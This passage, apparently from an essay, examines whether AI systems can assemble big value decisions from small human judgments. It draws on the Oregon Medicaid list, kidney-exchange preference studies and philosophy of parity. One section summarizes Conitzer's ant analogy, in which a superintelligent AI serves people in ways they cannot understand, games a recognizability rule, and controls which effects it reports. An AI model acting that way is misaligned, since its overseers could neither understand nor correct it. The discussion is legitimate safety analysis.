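If every step on the right is an improvement, the whole series must be an improvement too. So either some of the steps are worse than he thinks, or his preferences don't follow any single scale.

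Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997) and Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore (2006) argued that at least one step is worse than he thinks. If each setting really felt exactly like the one before it, setting 1,000 would be as painless as setting 0. Some steps must therefore hurt, even if he can't tell by comparing neighboring settings. He could find such a step by comparing both neighbors with setting 0, since at some point one will feel different from 0 and the other won't. Voorhoeve and Binmore also consider steps that are slightly but noticeably more painful. They suggest that people treat such small differences as zero, and that a rational person would revise this habit after seeing where it leads.

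Quinn thought that the self-torturer's preferences could be reasonable and that his mistake was choosing one step at a time. He should pick a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will look attractive when he gets there. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman made a related suggestion in 2012. A goal such as living without serious pain is vague, so no single step violates it, but a person who has the goal must still stop somewhere. On both accounts, he can judge each step correctly and still need to make a separate judgment about the whole series.

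Philosophers who study population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, have built similar chains. One starts with a million people who have excellent lives, each assigned a value of 100. The next population has twice as many people, each 10 percent worse off. Total well-being is 80 percent higher, and many people would call this an improvement. After 44 such steps, each life has a value below 1 and is barely worth living, but the population is so large that total well-being is higher than ever. Derek Parfit used the term "the Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that this last population is better than the first.

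Unlike the self-torturer, someone who cares only about the sum can accept both the steps and the conclusion without contradiction. Others hold that no number of barely tolerable lives could make up for the loss of excellent ones, so they have to reject a step that looks much like its neighbors. Larry Temkin has questioned whether a series of steps, each better than the last, must end in something better than the start.

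The reasons to trust the steps or the endpoints also differ between the two chains. The self-torturer can feel how bad setting 1,000 is, so his comparison of the endpoints deserves a lot of trust. Nobody can picture the last population in Parfit's case, and the study of birds in oil ponds suggests that people respond poorly to large numbers. Someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion may therefore be failing to grasp how many people there are. An AI system that asks only about single steps could lead a person to accept the last population without mentioning it, while a system that asks only about the endpoints would probably get the opposite answer. People would have to decide which of their judgments to revise, which is also a value question.

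### Do the parts have a fixed value at all?

The sum also assumes that each part has a value to contribute. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic. For example, a beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little or no value, and neither does bare awareness, but someone's awareness of a beautiful object can be very valuable. Moore also thought that a crime followed by punishment might be less bad than the crime alone, even though the punishment adds suffering.

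Moore held that each part keeps its own value wherever it occurs and that the whole has some additional value. Jonathan Dancy, who defends holism about reasons, goes further and argues that a fact can be a reason for something in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. Borrowing a book from someone normally gives you a reason to return it to them. But if you learn that they stole it from a library, you may have no reason to give it back to them.

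The rail example fits both descriptions. Following Moore, we can start from 6, subtract 3 for the line and 4 for the housing, and add 11 for having them together, which makes 10. Following Dancy, the line is worth −3 without housing and +8 with it. The totals are the same, and in both cases a system built on separate questions about each project will leave out the 11. For factoring, who is right matters less than whether such interactions are large and common.

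Critics of holism reply that the parts have fixed values if we describe them fully. Having borrowed a book from its rightful owner may always be a reason to return it, and a line to a district where people live may always be worth 8. The values can then be added up, but only because each small question now includes information about the other parts. The person who judges the line, for example, must also consider the housing. If enough of the parts depend on one another, each small question becomes as large as the original question.

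Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, raise a different doubt, which is that there may be no common scale for adding up the small judgments. They imagine a university choosing between two job candidates, one the stronger researcher and the other the better teacher. The committee can compare them as researchers or as teachers, but Walasek and Brown suggest that there is no general quality by which to compare one candidate's advantage in research with the other's in teaching. They apply the same idea to everyday choices, such as apartments that differ in rent and location.

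If Walasek and Brown are right, a person has to rely on rankings, which can make even one person's preferences go in a circle. Suppose the resident ranks the transit options on cost, reach and disruption, and prefers whichever of two options wins on more of the three. If her three rankings match those of the three councilors whose votes went in a circle, her preferences will too. Walasek and Brown admit they can't prove that there is no common scale, but they argue that many puzzling features of people's choices are easier to explain without one. People do make these choices, often without much trouble, so they may still have a common scale that is rough or varies with the situation.

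### How quickly the repairs make the question large again

An obvious repair is to ask about combinations. With the rail line and the housing there are only four, and the resident sees at once that she wants both. But each additional yes-or-no part doubles the number:

| What a person judges when there are ten yes-or-no parts | Number of items |
|---|---|
| Each part alone | 10 |
| All combinations within five separate pairs | 20 |
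| Each part alone and each possible pair | 55 |
| All combinations within two separate groups of five | 64 |
| All combinations | 1,024 |

At one minute each, 1,024 combinations would take about 17 hours, and the resident would have to remember her earlier answers to compare them. Brams and colleagues think voters would find it a burden to rank more than about eight combinations, which is how many three yes-or-no parts produce. Asking about combinations therefore works for two or three parts but quickly becomes impractical with more.

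Designers can greatly reduce the number of combinations people must judge if they know which parts interact. If ten parts fall into five pairs, and nothing in one pair affects the worth of another, people need to judge only 20 combinations, four at a time. Brams and colleagues estimate that grouping California's 28 propositions into about ten packages would give voters 60 to 90 choices, which is still a lot for one ballot. Grouping would also give power to whoever decides which questions belong together. Lang and Xia warn that clearly independent groups are far from the norm.

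If a whole has ten parts, and any two might interact but larger groups don't, the system needs 55 judgments, ten for the single parts and 45 for the pairs. Each is small enough for a person to weigh, and the system can calculate the rest. But the person has to give numbers instead of yes or no, and if groups of three matter too, the system needs another 120 judgments.

A shared budget connects every project to every other, but the resident can still judge them one at a time if the value of a package, before counting cost, is the sum of the values of its projects. She can say how much each project is worth to her, and the system can work out which package is best for the money available, without anyone having to compare all 1,024.

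It can also help to ask the questions in the right order. In another of Lang and Xia's examples, a group chooses a menu with six options for each of four items. That makes 1,296 possible menus, but someone who wants red wine with meat and white wine with anything else can answer easily if the group settles the main course first. The method works as long as each person's view of a part does not depend on parts that are still undecided. No order works for the rail line and the housing, because her view of each depends on the other. She could look ahead if she made both decisions herself, but if other people decide on the housing later, she again has to guess what they will choose. Lacy and Niou find that voting in sequence still never selects an outcome that every voter ranks last.

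The system could instead show people the total and ask whether they accept it. This works very well for the three employees, who would all refuse the pay sacrifice as soon as they saw it, and would also work for the self-torturer. Grandi and colleagues found that repeating a vote on two related issues may improve the result, because people can respond to the previous round.

But review can fail even when the total is easy to understand. Suppose the system tells the resident that the city will build nothing, and asks whether she would change either decision. Adding only the line would take her from 6 to 3, and adding only the housing would take her to 2, so she approves the plan. She would find the better plan only if she considered changing both decisions together. With ten parts, there are ten single changes, 45 pairs and 120 groups of three to consider. And if the whole is too large for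 her to weigh, she may notice a glaring fault in it but can't be expected to judge it properly.

Choosing different parts is often the better solution. The line and the housing interact mainly because of facts about who would use them, and an AI system can handle facts. Instead of asking about the projects, it could ask the resident about the things she wants from them. Suppose these are open land, homes and journeys to work, and that her values for the four outcomes come from them in this way:

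| | Open land | Homes | Journeys to work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Line alone | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Housing alone | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The system predicts how much of each thing every plan would provide, and she judges what each amount is worth. Her values are separable across these three columns, though not across the two projects, so her small judgments add up to the right total and she never has to think about combinations of projects.

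This solution works only when the interaction is a matter of fact. It doesn't help when the things people ultimately care about affect one another's worth, as in Moore's example of crime and punishment. Fairness often works like this. A longer walk, a higher rent and the loss of a night bus may each be a modest burden if they fall on three different households. If all three fall on the same family, it may have to move, and many people would also think it unfair for one family to bear everything. Someone who judges the three burdens separately will not see this unless the question also includes who else has already lost something.

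## What happened when large value decisions were built from small judgments?

In 1989, Oregon's legislature set up a commission to rank health services from most to least important. The state wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to uninsured residents, and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. The legislature would fund the list from the top down until the money ran out. Nobody can weigh hundreds of treatments against one another at once, so the commission asked the public small questions and put the answers into a formula.

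### How Oregon built its first list

*Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, part of a 1992 evaluation by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the questions. The 1,001 people who completed a telephone interview in early 1990 rated 23 symptoms and other health problems, such as stomach aches or trouble falling asleep, and six limits on what a person can do, such as having to use a walker or wheelchair. The scale ran from 0, as bad as death, to 100, good health. The interviewers presented almost all of the symptoms one at a time and asked people to imagine having only that problem, permanently.

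The commission turned each rating into a weight. Someone who gave the best possible health 90 and trouble talking 72 contributed −(90 − 72)/100, or −0.18, and the weight for trouble talking was the average of everyone's contributions. Clinicians could then describe a patient's condition by choosing up to three limits and one symptom. The patient's well-being was

W = 1 + (the sum of the weights),

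where 1 is perfect health and 0 is death. To compare treatments, an analyst divides what each one costs by the health it produces:

cost ÷ (gain in W × years the gain lasts).

Treatments with a lower result rank higher. In May 1990, the state released a draft list of treatments ranked by cost-effectiveness (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

*The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) reports that the list ranked dental caps for exposed or nearly exposed pulp about as high as surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can kill the woman. The paper uses a simple example to show how this can happen. Suppose one treatment costs $100 and gives each patient the equivalent of a hundredth of a year in full health, while another costs $10,000 and gives a full year. Both cost $10,000 per year of health, so the formula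 ranks them equally, even though the $100 treatment does little for any one patient. The commissioners found the rankings counterintuitive and never sent the list to the legislature.

### What the commissioners changed

The Oregon Health Services Commission started again with larger judgments. Its *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) describes how the commissioners sorted treatments into categories, ranked the categories, and ordered the treatments within each category by net benefit. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, and those that bring little or no improvement came last. An appendectomy therefore started far ahead of a dental cap, regardless of their cost per year of health. The commissioners then moved individual treatments that still seemed out of place.

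The new list had 709 pairs of conditions and treatments, and the state proposed to cover 587 of them. In *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992), the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the order ultimately depended on the commissioners' judgments, because the available information about what treatments achieve was far too poor to rank them scientifically. The agency also found that net benefit, the part of the method that used the public's ratings, had little influence on the order.

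The federal government rejected the plan in 1992, saying it discriminated against people with disabilities. The list that took effect in February 1994 began with a computer sort based only on whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The sort did not use the ratings from the telephone survey. The commissioners then moved about 75 percent of the lines by hand, according to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*, so their overall judgments decided where most treatments ended up.

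### Was the fault in the data, the formula or the splitting?

The data were poor. Besides the missing information about outcomes, a single line on the list could include patients with both very good and very poor prognoses. In the survey, 38 percent of respondents gave logically inconsistent answers. For example, 13 percent rated the best possible health below 100 and later gave a higher score to something like ear pain, and eight people rated the best possible state below the worst.

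Better data would have moved many lines in the ranking, but the commissioners could still have objected to a formula that counts a hundred tiny benefits as equal to one large one. David Hadorn, who had advised the commission, argued in 1991 that cost-effectiveness itself was at fault because it leaves out the "rule of rescue", people's desire to save someone whose life is in danger even when the same money would produce more total health elsewhere. If he is right, the commissioners rejected the way the formula added up benefits, not the numbers that went into it.

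Splitting also distorted the numbers. One series of questions began with a person who has to stay in a hospital or nursing home, has to be in bed or in a wheelchair that someone else controls, needs help to eat or go to the bathroom, and loses consciousness from seizures or blackouts. The interviewer then took away one problem at a time, and each problem's weight was the difference made by removing it. The weight for losing consciousness was only −0.114, because the person was still in a terrible condition without that problem. It was −0.407 in an earlier California survey, on which Oregon based its questions. Being in bed or in a wheelchair was the last problem left, so its weight was the full distance from the best health, −0.560, compared with −0.077 in California.

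The Office of Technology Assessment says the order of the questions is only a possible explanation for such gaps. It also found that 15 of the 27 weights that could be compared were within 20 percent of California's, which is surprisingly close for surveys with such different methods.

But the formula added the weights as if each meant the same thing in any company. The four problems in the "worst" state add up to −0.829, which leaves a well-being of 0.171. Now take someone who has to be in bed or in a wheelchair that someone else controls, and who also has trouble with alcohol or drugs, which had a weight of −0.455. Their well-being is

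1 − 0.560 − 0.455 = −0.015,

slightly worse than death, and well below the state that interviewers had presented as the worst possible. Probably very few respondents would have agreed if they had heard the two problems together. Their values were not separable, and the survey had no question that could show it.

People also tend to exaggerate minor problems when they rate them alone on a scale that ends in death. Baron and Ubel cite a study that asked about a small cyst on the hand that causes mild pain about once a month. The average rating was 92, where 0 is death and 100 is perfect health. Taken literally, curing about twelve such cysts does as much good as saving a life. A formula that divides benefit by cost will then rank cheap treatments for minor problems higher.

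### Were the commissioners right to trust their reaction?

People who think a ranked list looks wrong may themselves be mistaken. Baron and Ubel asked 70 people online to rate the value of 16 treatments, taking cost into account. Each person then saw the treatments ranked by the ratings they had given, with the costs still shown, and could say which were too high or too low. Forty-seven wanted to change something. They tended to move up expensive or highly beneficial treatments, although the correlations were only about 0.1.

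Baron and Ubel think that people consider both cost and benefit when they have to supply a number, but look mostly at benefit when they compare items on a list. They describe an older experiment on two highway safety programs, one that saved 100 lives for $55 million and one that saved 30 lives for $12 million. Most people chose the larger program. But when similar people had to say how many lives the larger program would need to save to be as attractive as the smaller one, they usually named a number above 100, which implies that they valued the smaller program more.

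So people may weigh cost differently depending on the form of the question. In a second experiment, Baron and Ubel first asked people whether a treatment does more or less than half as much good as preventing death. People were then less inclined to change the list, so at least some of the conflict came from careless use of the scale. Neither experiment shows which form of the question gets answers closer to what people would say after full reflection. The Oregon commissioners may have corrected some of the formula's errors while adding their own elsewhere.

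### A formula that needed few corrections

The commission built a new list in 2006 and changed fewer than 5 percent of its lines by hand. It first ranked nine categories, from maternity and newborn care down to care with little or no effect on health, and gave them weights from 100 to 1. Physicians then rated every line on several scales. Apart from an extra term for preventing complications, which applied in two categories, the score was

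category weight × (healthy life years + suffering + population effects + vulnerability) × effectiveness × need for service.

Treatment for schizophrenia scored 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600. Treatment for a mild sprain scored 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1 = 2.

This formula multiplies the parts that depend on one another, so a treatment with no effect scores zero no matter how much suffering the disease causes. A sum would not guarantee that. Cost, which had caused the first list to fail, now only broke ties.

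The low rate of corrections is weaker evidence for splitting than it looks. The commissioners adopted the category weights because the weights usually ranked treatments from different categories in an order that seemed right to them. They had fitted the formula to their overall judgments, so it's not surprising that they agreed with most of the results.

Oregon has used a prioritized list for more than 30 years, but the state now plans to replace it. COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon's Prioritized List* (2025) reports that six of the 11 members of a state work group voted to keep the list if the law allows.

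### Does dividing a consideration make it count for more?

A formula's results can also depend on how finely its designers divide each consideration. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the attributes in value trees, which are diagrams that divide objectives into more specific attributes. Every tree had three objectives, divided into a total of three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of a tree. This splitting bias appeared with several ways of asking for weights, but it was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options than when people weighted the attributes separately.

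*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that people start by giving every attribute the same weight and then adjust too little. Suppose the true weights of the resident choosing between transit designs are 40 percent for cost, 40 percent for reach and 20 percent for disruption, but she moves only halfway from equal weights to these. With three attributes, disruption starts at 33 percent and ends at about 27. If the AI system splits disruption into noise, dust and closed streets, there are five attributes at 20 percent each, so disruption starts at 60 percent and ends at 40, although her values haven't changed.

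Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that averages over large groups don't show what any individual does, and that averaging by itself tends to even out the weights. The resident may therefore not have the bias. This is less reassuring for a city that adds up its residents' weights, because it would act on the average.

A designer can produce the same effect even when the people who answer are unbiased. In Oregon's 2006 formula, population effects and the vulnerability of the people affected each have a scale from 0 to 5, so together they can contribute as much as healthy life years, which has a scale from 0 to 10. If the commission had merged them into one scale from 0 to 5, they could have contributed only half as much. Developers face the same choice when they grade AI answers with rubrics that award points for separate criteria. If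 three criteria cover tone and one covers honesty, and each is worth a point, tone counts three times as much as honesty unless someone corrects the weights.

### When adding up beats an overall impression

The best evidence for splitting large decisions into small judgments comes from research on prediction. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' forecasts of outcomes, such as whether a student would succeed, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas usually did at least as well.

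Robyn Dawes went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He argued that a sum of separate ratings often predicts better than an expert's overall impression, even when the ratings are weighted equally instead of optimally. In his view, people are good at knowing which things matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them.

Equal weights can do well because the exact weights often make little difference. Suppose three unrelated considerations, measured on comparable scales, should have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The correct total and a total with equal weights have a correlation of

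(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) ÷ √(3 × (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²)) ≈ 0.94.

Someone who ranks hundreds of students will get nearly the same order either way.

This helps less with value questions, because Meehl and Dawes had outcomes to check against. Researchers can wait to see whether the student graduates and learn whether the formula or the professor was right. The resident's answer would have to be checked against the verdict she would give with full understanding, which nobody observes. If a sum of her ratings favors design A and her overall judgment favors B, no later event will show which was correct. She also has only one choice to make, and if it is close, a small error in the weights can reverse it.

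Part of the case for formulas also applies to value questions. An expert who sees the same file on two days may rate it differently, while a formula gives the same result each time. If people's answers to value questions also vary for no good reason, a model based on many of a person's answers could be closer to her considered view than any single answer.

### Learning priorities from many small choices

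Kidney exchanges let patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, and sometimes several sets do equally well. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used judgments from the public to break such ties.

The researchers first asked 100 people to name characteristics of patients that ought or ought not to count, and kept the three that the most people thought should count: age, health-related behavior and general health. They then described eight patients, one for each combination of age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major health problem, or skin cancer in remission). Another 289 people chose between the two patients in each of the 28 possible pairs. They chose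 the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94 percent of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission in 6.4 percent.

To turn these choices into scores, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people choose patient i over patient j is

pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The most popular patient scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. These scores mean that about four people in five would pick the healthy patient. All of them might have only a slight preference, so the scores don't show that people considered it four times as important to save the healthy patient.

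Freedman and colleagues did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants, because nobody had compared two patients of one kind with three of another. Within that limit, only the order of the patients mattered much. When the team replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, such as 1, 0.999 and 0.998, the matches hardly changed.

A simple additive model also fit well. It gives each of the three characteristics one weight, with no interactions, and ranks the eight patients in the same order as a model that scores every patient separately. The published table lists some of the simpler model's scores beside the wrong patients, but only one arrangement of the scores fits the model. This result describes the group as a whole and covers only two levels of each characteristic, so individuals could still have had more complicated views.

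Yet people comparing two patients at a time could not see how their choices would change each group's chance of a match. In simulations of five years of matching, the standard and the adapted algorithm each found a match for about 62 percent of patients. The standard algorithm gave all eight kinds of patients about the same chance, while the adapted one matched the most preferred kind nearly twice as often as the least preferred. The change mostly affected patients and donors with hard-to-match blood types, since the others could usually find a match anyway.

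Someone who picked the younger patient in every pair had not considered whether old people with hard-to-match blood should lose out year after year. Freedman and colleagues do not say whether the result counts for or against such priorities. They present the study as a proof of concept and say that a real exchange would have to involve patients, donors, surgeons and others. A city or hospital that wanted to defer to the public would also have to show people the simulation's results and ask if they accepted them.

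### Do people give the same answer twice?

Surveys like this usually question each person once. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated some of their comparisons between kidney patients across ten sessions. People sometimes answered the same comparison differently, and models trained on different sessions with the same person made significantly different predictions. Who receives a kidney might therefore depend on which day a system learned the person's values.

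When someone answers the same question differently, she may have slipped or changed her mind. If she slipped, the system should average her answers, but if she changed her mind, it should drop the old ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) has a design that can help tell the two apart. Participants judged kidney patients described by eight characteristics in five sessions, and six of the cases appeared twice in every session. If someone contradicts herself within an hour, a slip is the likelier explanation. If she is consistent within each session but switches between sessions, she may have changed her mind.

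She may also have had no settled view at the start. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that people may need time or experience to work out how they want to decide, and that this may be one reason different models fit their choices at different times. If so, she was still working out her view when she gave the early answers, and it would be a mistake to average them with the later ones.

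### What simple models miss

A model can also be wrong about how a person combines considerations. Many models assume that people add up points for each characteristic. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani et al., 2025) describes interviews in which participants compared kidney patients and explained their reasoning. It reports that many of them used rules with thresholds, which a model that adds points can't represent.

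For example, suppose someone ignores a patient's drinking up to three drinks a day, but always puts heavier drinkers last. Otherwise she picks whoever would gain more years of life. She prefers a patient with three drinks and ten years to one with no drinks and eight years. She also prefers the patient with no drinks and eight years to one with six drinks and twenty years. Let a model give one point per year and subtract w points per drink. To match both choices, it needs

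10 − 3w > 8 and 20 − 6w < 8.

So no value of w works, because it would have to be both below 0.67 and above 2. If her choices rarely involve heavy drinkers, the model may still predict most of them correctly but fail when the threshold matters. The same would happen with the resident if she treats a way home for night workers as a right.

Keswani and colleagues argue that developers should be able to build systems that reason as their users would with enough time and information. They asked 150 people in the US to compare three kinds of AI system, assuming all were equally accurate. A clear majority preferred the one with human reasoning in five of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, medical allocation and bail decisions. The survey may have encouraged this answer by describing that system as reasoning like "a thoughtful, informed person" and an alternative as possibly feeling "foreign".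 It measured what people say they want and did not test whether such a system would reach verdicts closer to their own.

A system that reasons like the resident would still be predicting her verdict rather than deferring to her, but if she can understand its reasoning, she can correct it. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing people a model of their own choices and letting them change it. They imagine a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but strongly favors graduates of elite universities in her choices. The system could point out the conflict and ask whether it should change the model or she should change her decisions.

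## Which value questions resist compression?

Oregon's commissioners could not weigh hundreds of treatments at once, but a doctor could have explained any one of them in a few minutes. Other value questions may be hard for reasons that have little to do with size. A question might depend on an idea that nobody can explain to the person deciding, or it might have no answer that is better than the others. The person might refuse to answer it, or need to live through something before she can. We can distinguish these cases from merely large questions by asking whether more time, paper and explanation would help.

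### Options that people cannot conceive

Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, because giving one would require thinking of it. In a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI, Conitzer therefore imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with their interests. The humans do what the ants want, as the ants' concepts define it, and describe their lives in short memoirs.

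In one memoir, humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near an ant colony. To feel it more often, they cover much of the land with anteater farms, drop the animals beside the colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first, which saddens the humans, but on average the arrangement maximizes their satisfaction. If the ants understood it, they would rather have no humans around. But they have no concept of a farm, and nobody could explain it to them even afterwards. In the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, people can at least see in hindsight what they should have expected. Conitzer thinks people might never be able to understand what a superintelligent system had done to them.

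One precaution would be to allow the humans only actions that ants can recognize. In another memoir, humans under this rule discover that a fungus is killing the ants. They lead infected ants away from the colony and keep others from following, but they are not allowed to develop an antifungal, because it is too far beyond what ants could understand. Many colonies collapse. Similarly, an AI system that acted only on questions people could rule on would have to leave out some of the most helpful things it could do. The rule might not even prevent abuse. Conitzer points out that the humans could lead ants toward anteaters, an action ants recognize, and then get their satisfaction by killing the anteaters at the last moment.

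But someone who can't understand an option may still understand its effects. In another memoir, the humans are only allowed to pass on information. They manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but not what an infectious disease is. Humans like these could not have explained anteater farms, but they might have conveyed that many more anteaters were coming, and that may be all that matters to an ant. Similarly, a resident who couldn't follow how a new technology worked could still reject it on learning that it would make her children ill. A question is therefore outside her concepts only if she can't grasp the effects that would decide it for her. That leaves fewer questions outside her concepts, but it gives the AI system a lot of control, because the system chooses which effects to report and she can't ask about effects she has no words for.

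### Are people in the ants' position?

Conitzer contrasts the ants' position with a milder scenario, in which an AI system surpasses everyone but people can still follow it. The system understands each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, or as people could after a few generations of work. This might happen if human intelligence is already close to a ceiling, but he finds that implausible because humans appeared so recently. It might also happen if language, culture and help from AI systems let human understanding keep growing. He finds this more plausible, but it requires that nothing important is permanently beyond human brains, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit, since people have had a century to develop a good intuitive understanding of it and have made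 little progress.

Quantum physics also shows how people get past this kind of limit. Physicists can't picture what an electron is doing, but they can calculate it, and engineers have used the results to build lasers and computer chips. Language and mathematics make this possible by letting people name things they can't picture, define them in terms of other things, and write out reasoning that is too long to hold in mind. A three-year-old can learn from a picture book what a farm is, which no lesson could teach an ant. The gap between people and a superintelligent system might be more like the one between a child and an adult than the one between an ant and a person. Conitzer's argument is only about AI that is to people roughly as people are to ants. He describes other dangerous systems that don't fit that description, such as one that is far better than people at engineering but worse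 at understanding the world in some other ways.

Defining an idea in words may still not be enough for the resident to judge it. She could follow every line of a ten-thousand-page definition and have no sense of whether the thing is good or bad. If she needed forty years of study to develop that sense, a city couldn't wait for her answer, and her values might have changed by then.

The argument that people could never understand some value questions, however much help they got, therefore rests on an analogy and on the lack of any guarantee that human understanding can keep growing. That is enough to take the possibility seriously if AI systems become that capable, but not enough to estimate how many such questions there would be.

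### Choices in which neither option is better

People can also understand both options and still find that neither is better. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home with his elderly mother. Wang argues that the choice would still have been hard even if the student could have predicted exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much staying would help his mother.

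Perhaps the two options are simply equal. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to rule this out. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives a version about a career in law and a career in philosophy:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The law career with an extra $1,000 in salary is better than the original law career.
3. The law career with the extra $1,000 is not better than the philosophy career.
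4. So the two original careers are not equally good.

If they were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other, and the $1,000 would decide the matter.

Many philosophers conclude that such options can't be compared. Chang thinks they can, because there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they aren't equally creative either. Imagine a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is comparable with the bad sculptor, since he is clearly more creative. If such a small change can never make comparable people incomparable, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

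### Is it only ignorance or vagueness?

Skeptics reply that one career may well be better and that we don't know which. Chang answers with the example of choosing between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. Someone who has tasted both can judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. She has nothing left to find out, because she is the authority on how they taste to her.

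Chang acknowledges that a skeptic can accept this for drinks and still say that careers are different. So she also describes a hiring committee whose members study everything two philosophers have written, argue about it at length and conclude that neither has shown more talent. The members think they have positive evidence that neither is better, so they don't feel uncertain. A skeptic who says they are mistaken has to explain why careful people keep making this mistake.

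Another version of the argument doesn't rely on anyone's judgment of a particular pair. Imagine a law career that pays so little that it is clearly worse than the philosophy career, and whose salary then rises a dollar at a time until it is clearly better. If a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, at some salary in between the law career must be neither. The two careers can't be equal at that salary either. If they were, the law career would be worse with fifty cents less and better with fifty cents more, so a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one.

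This looks a lot like the old puzzle about baldness, in which losing one hair never makes anyone bald, so it seems nobody can go bald. The puzzle arises because "bald" is vague, and "better" may be vague too. Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, distinguishes hard from soft incommensurateness and holds that the soft kind is simply vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that, on this view, one of the three usual relations holds between the careers, but it is indeterminate which.

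*The small improvement argument* (2008) claims that the argument it is named after can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects to the line of sculptors on similar grounds. Chang denies that her arguments depend on vagueness, and philosophers have not settled the dispute.

For a resident who finds neither transit design better, these views differ in what she could gain from more study:

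| Why neither design seems better | Would more time and explanation help? | Her considered verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yes, if she can get the missing facts | A, B or a tie |
| Vagueness | Only if she also decides more exactly what she means by "better" | Indeterminate |
| Incomparability | No | The designs can't be compared |
| Parity | No | Neither is better, and they are not equal |

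### How to ask about options on a par

A question about options on a par can still be easy to shorten. A summary of the two designs could be perfectly faithful if the resident can answer "neither". If she has to pick one, the summary fails in the same way as one that leaves out her favorite option, and her answer may change with the wording. That change would look like a framing effect, even if each summary told her everything she needed.

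The AI system also has to distinguish "neither" from a tie. It could ask whether she would prefer design A if the city added a few benches to it. If the designs were tied, the benches would make her prefer A. If she still has no preference, the system should not let the benches, or a small saving, determine what the city builds.

Wang argues that current AI agents can't make this distinction because their designers build them to find the best option. If an agent combines all its goals into one score, one option can only score higher than, lower than or the same as another. An agent can instead list every option for which no alternative is better on one goal without being worse on another. But Wang notes that such a list would include both options in a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

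Asking the resident repeatedly can leave her worse off. Suppose design B is on a par with design A, and also with A plus benches. If she may pick either of two designs on a par, she could give up A with benches for B one year and B for plain A the next, ending up with a design she likes less than the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same problem with a series of career changes and gives several replies. Broome replies that someone who chooses B over the better version of A has also chosen it over the worse one, so she should stay with B unless she disowns her earlier choice. An AI system could remind her of that choice only if it kept a record.

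The philosopher Caspar Hare has a puzzle in which two accurate ways of presenting a choice point to different answers. In a transit version, the city will toss a coin under one of these plans:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | A with benches | B with benches |
| Plan Y | B | A |

One summary could state that both plans give each design an even chance and that only plan X includes benches. The resident would then choose X. Another summary could cover the two results of the toss separately. If the coin comes up heads, she has no preference between A with benches and B, and if it comes up tails, she has none between B with benches and A. She then seems to have no reason to prefer X. More explanation may not help, because she can understand both summaries fully and still not know which to follow.

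Philosophers also disagree about whether the resident needs to make the choice herself. On one view, a choice is justified as long as no other option is better, so she could flip a coin. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, thinks it is roughly right that a person may choose either of two options on a par. But in *Human in the Loop!*, Chang denies that the comparison between such options ever entitles anyone to decide by coin flip, though she allows this for incomparable options. She holds that people can commit themselves to one option and so create a new reason for choosing it. If Chang is right, the resident's answer matters a great deal, even though the resident had no considered preference for the system to discover.

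### Trades that people refuse to consider

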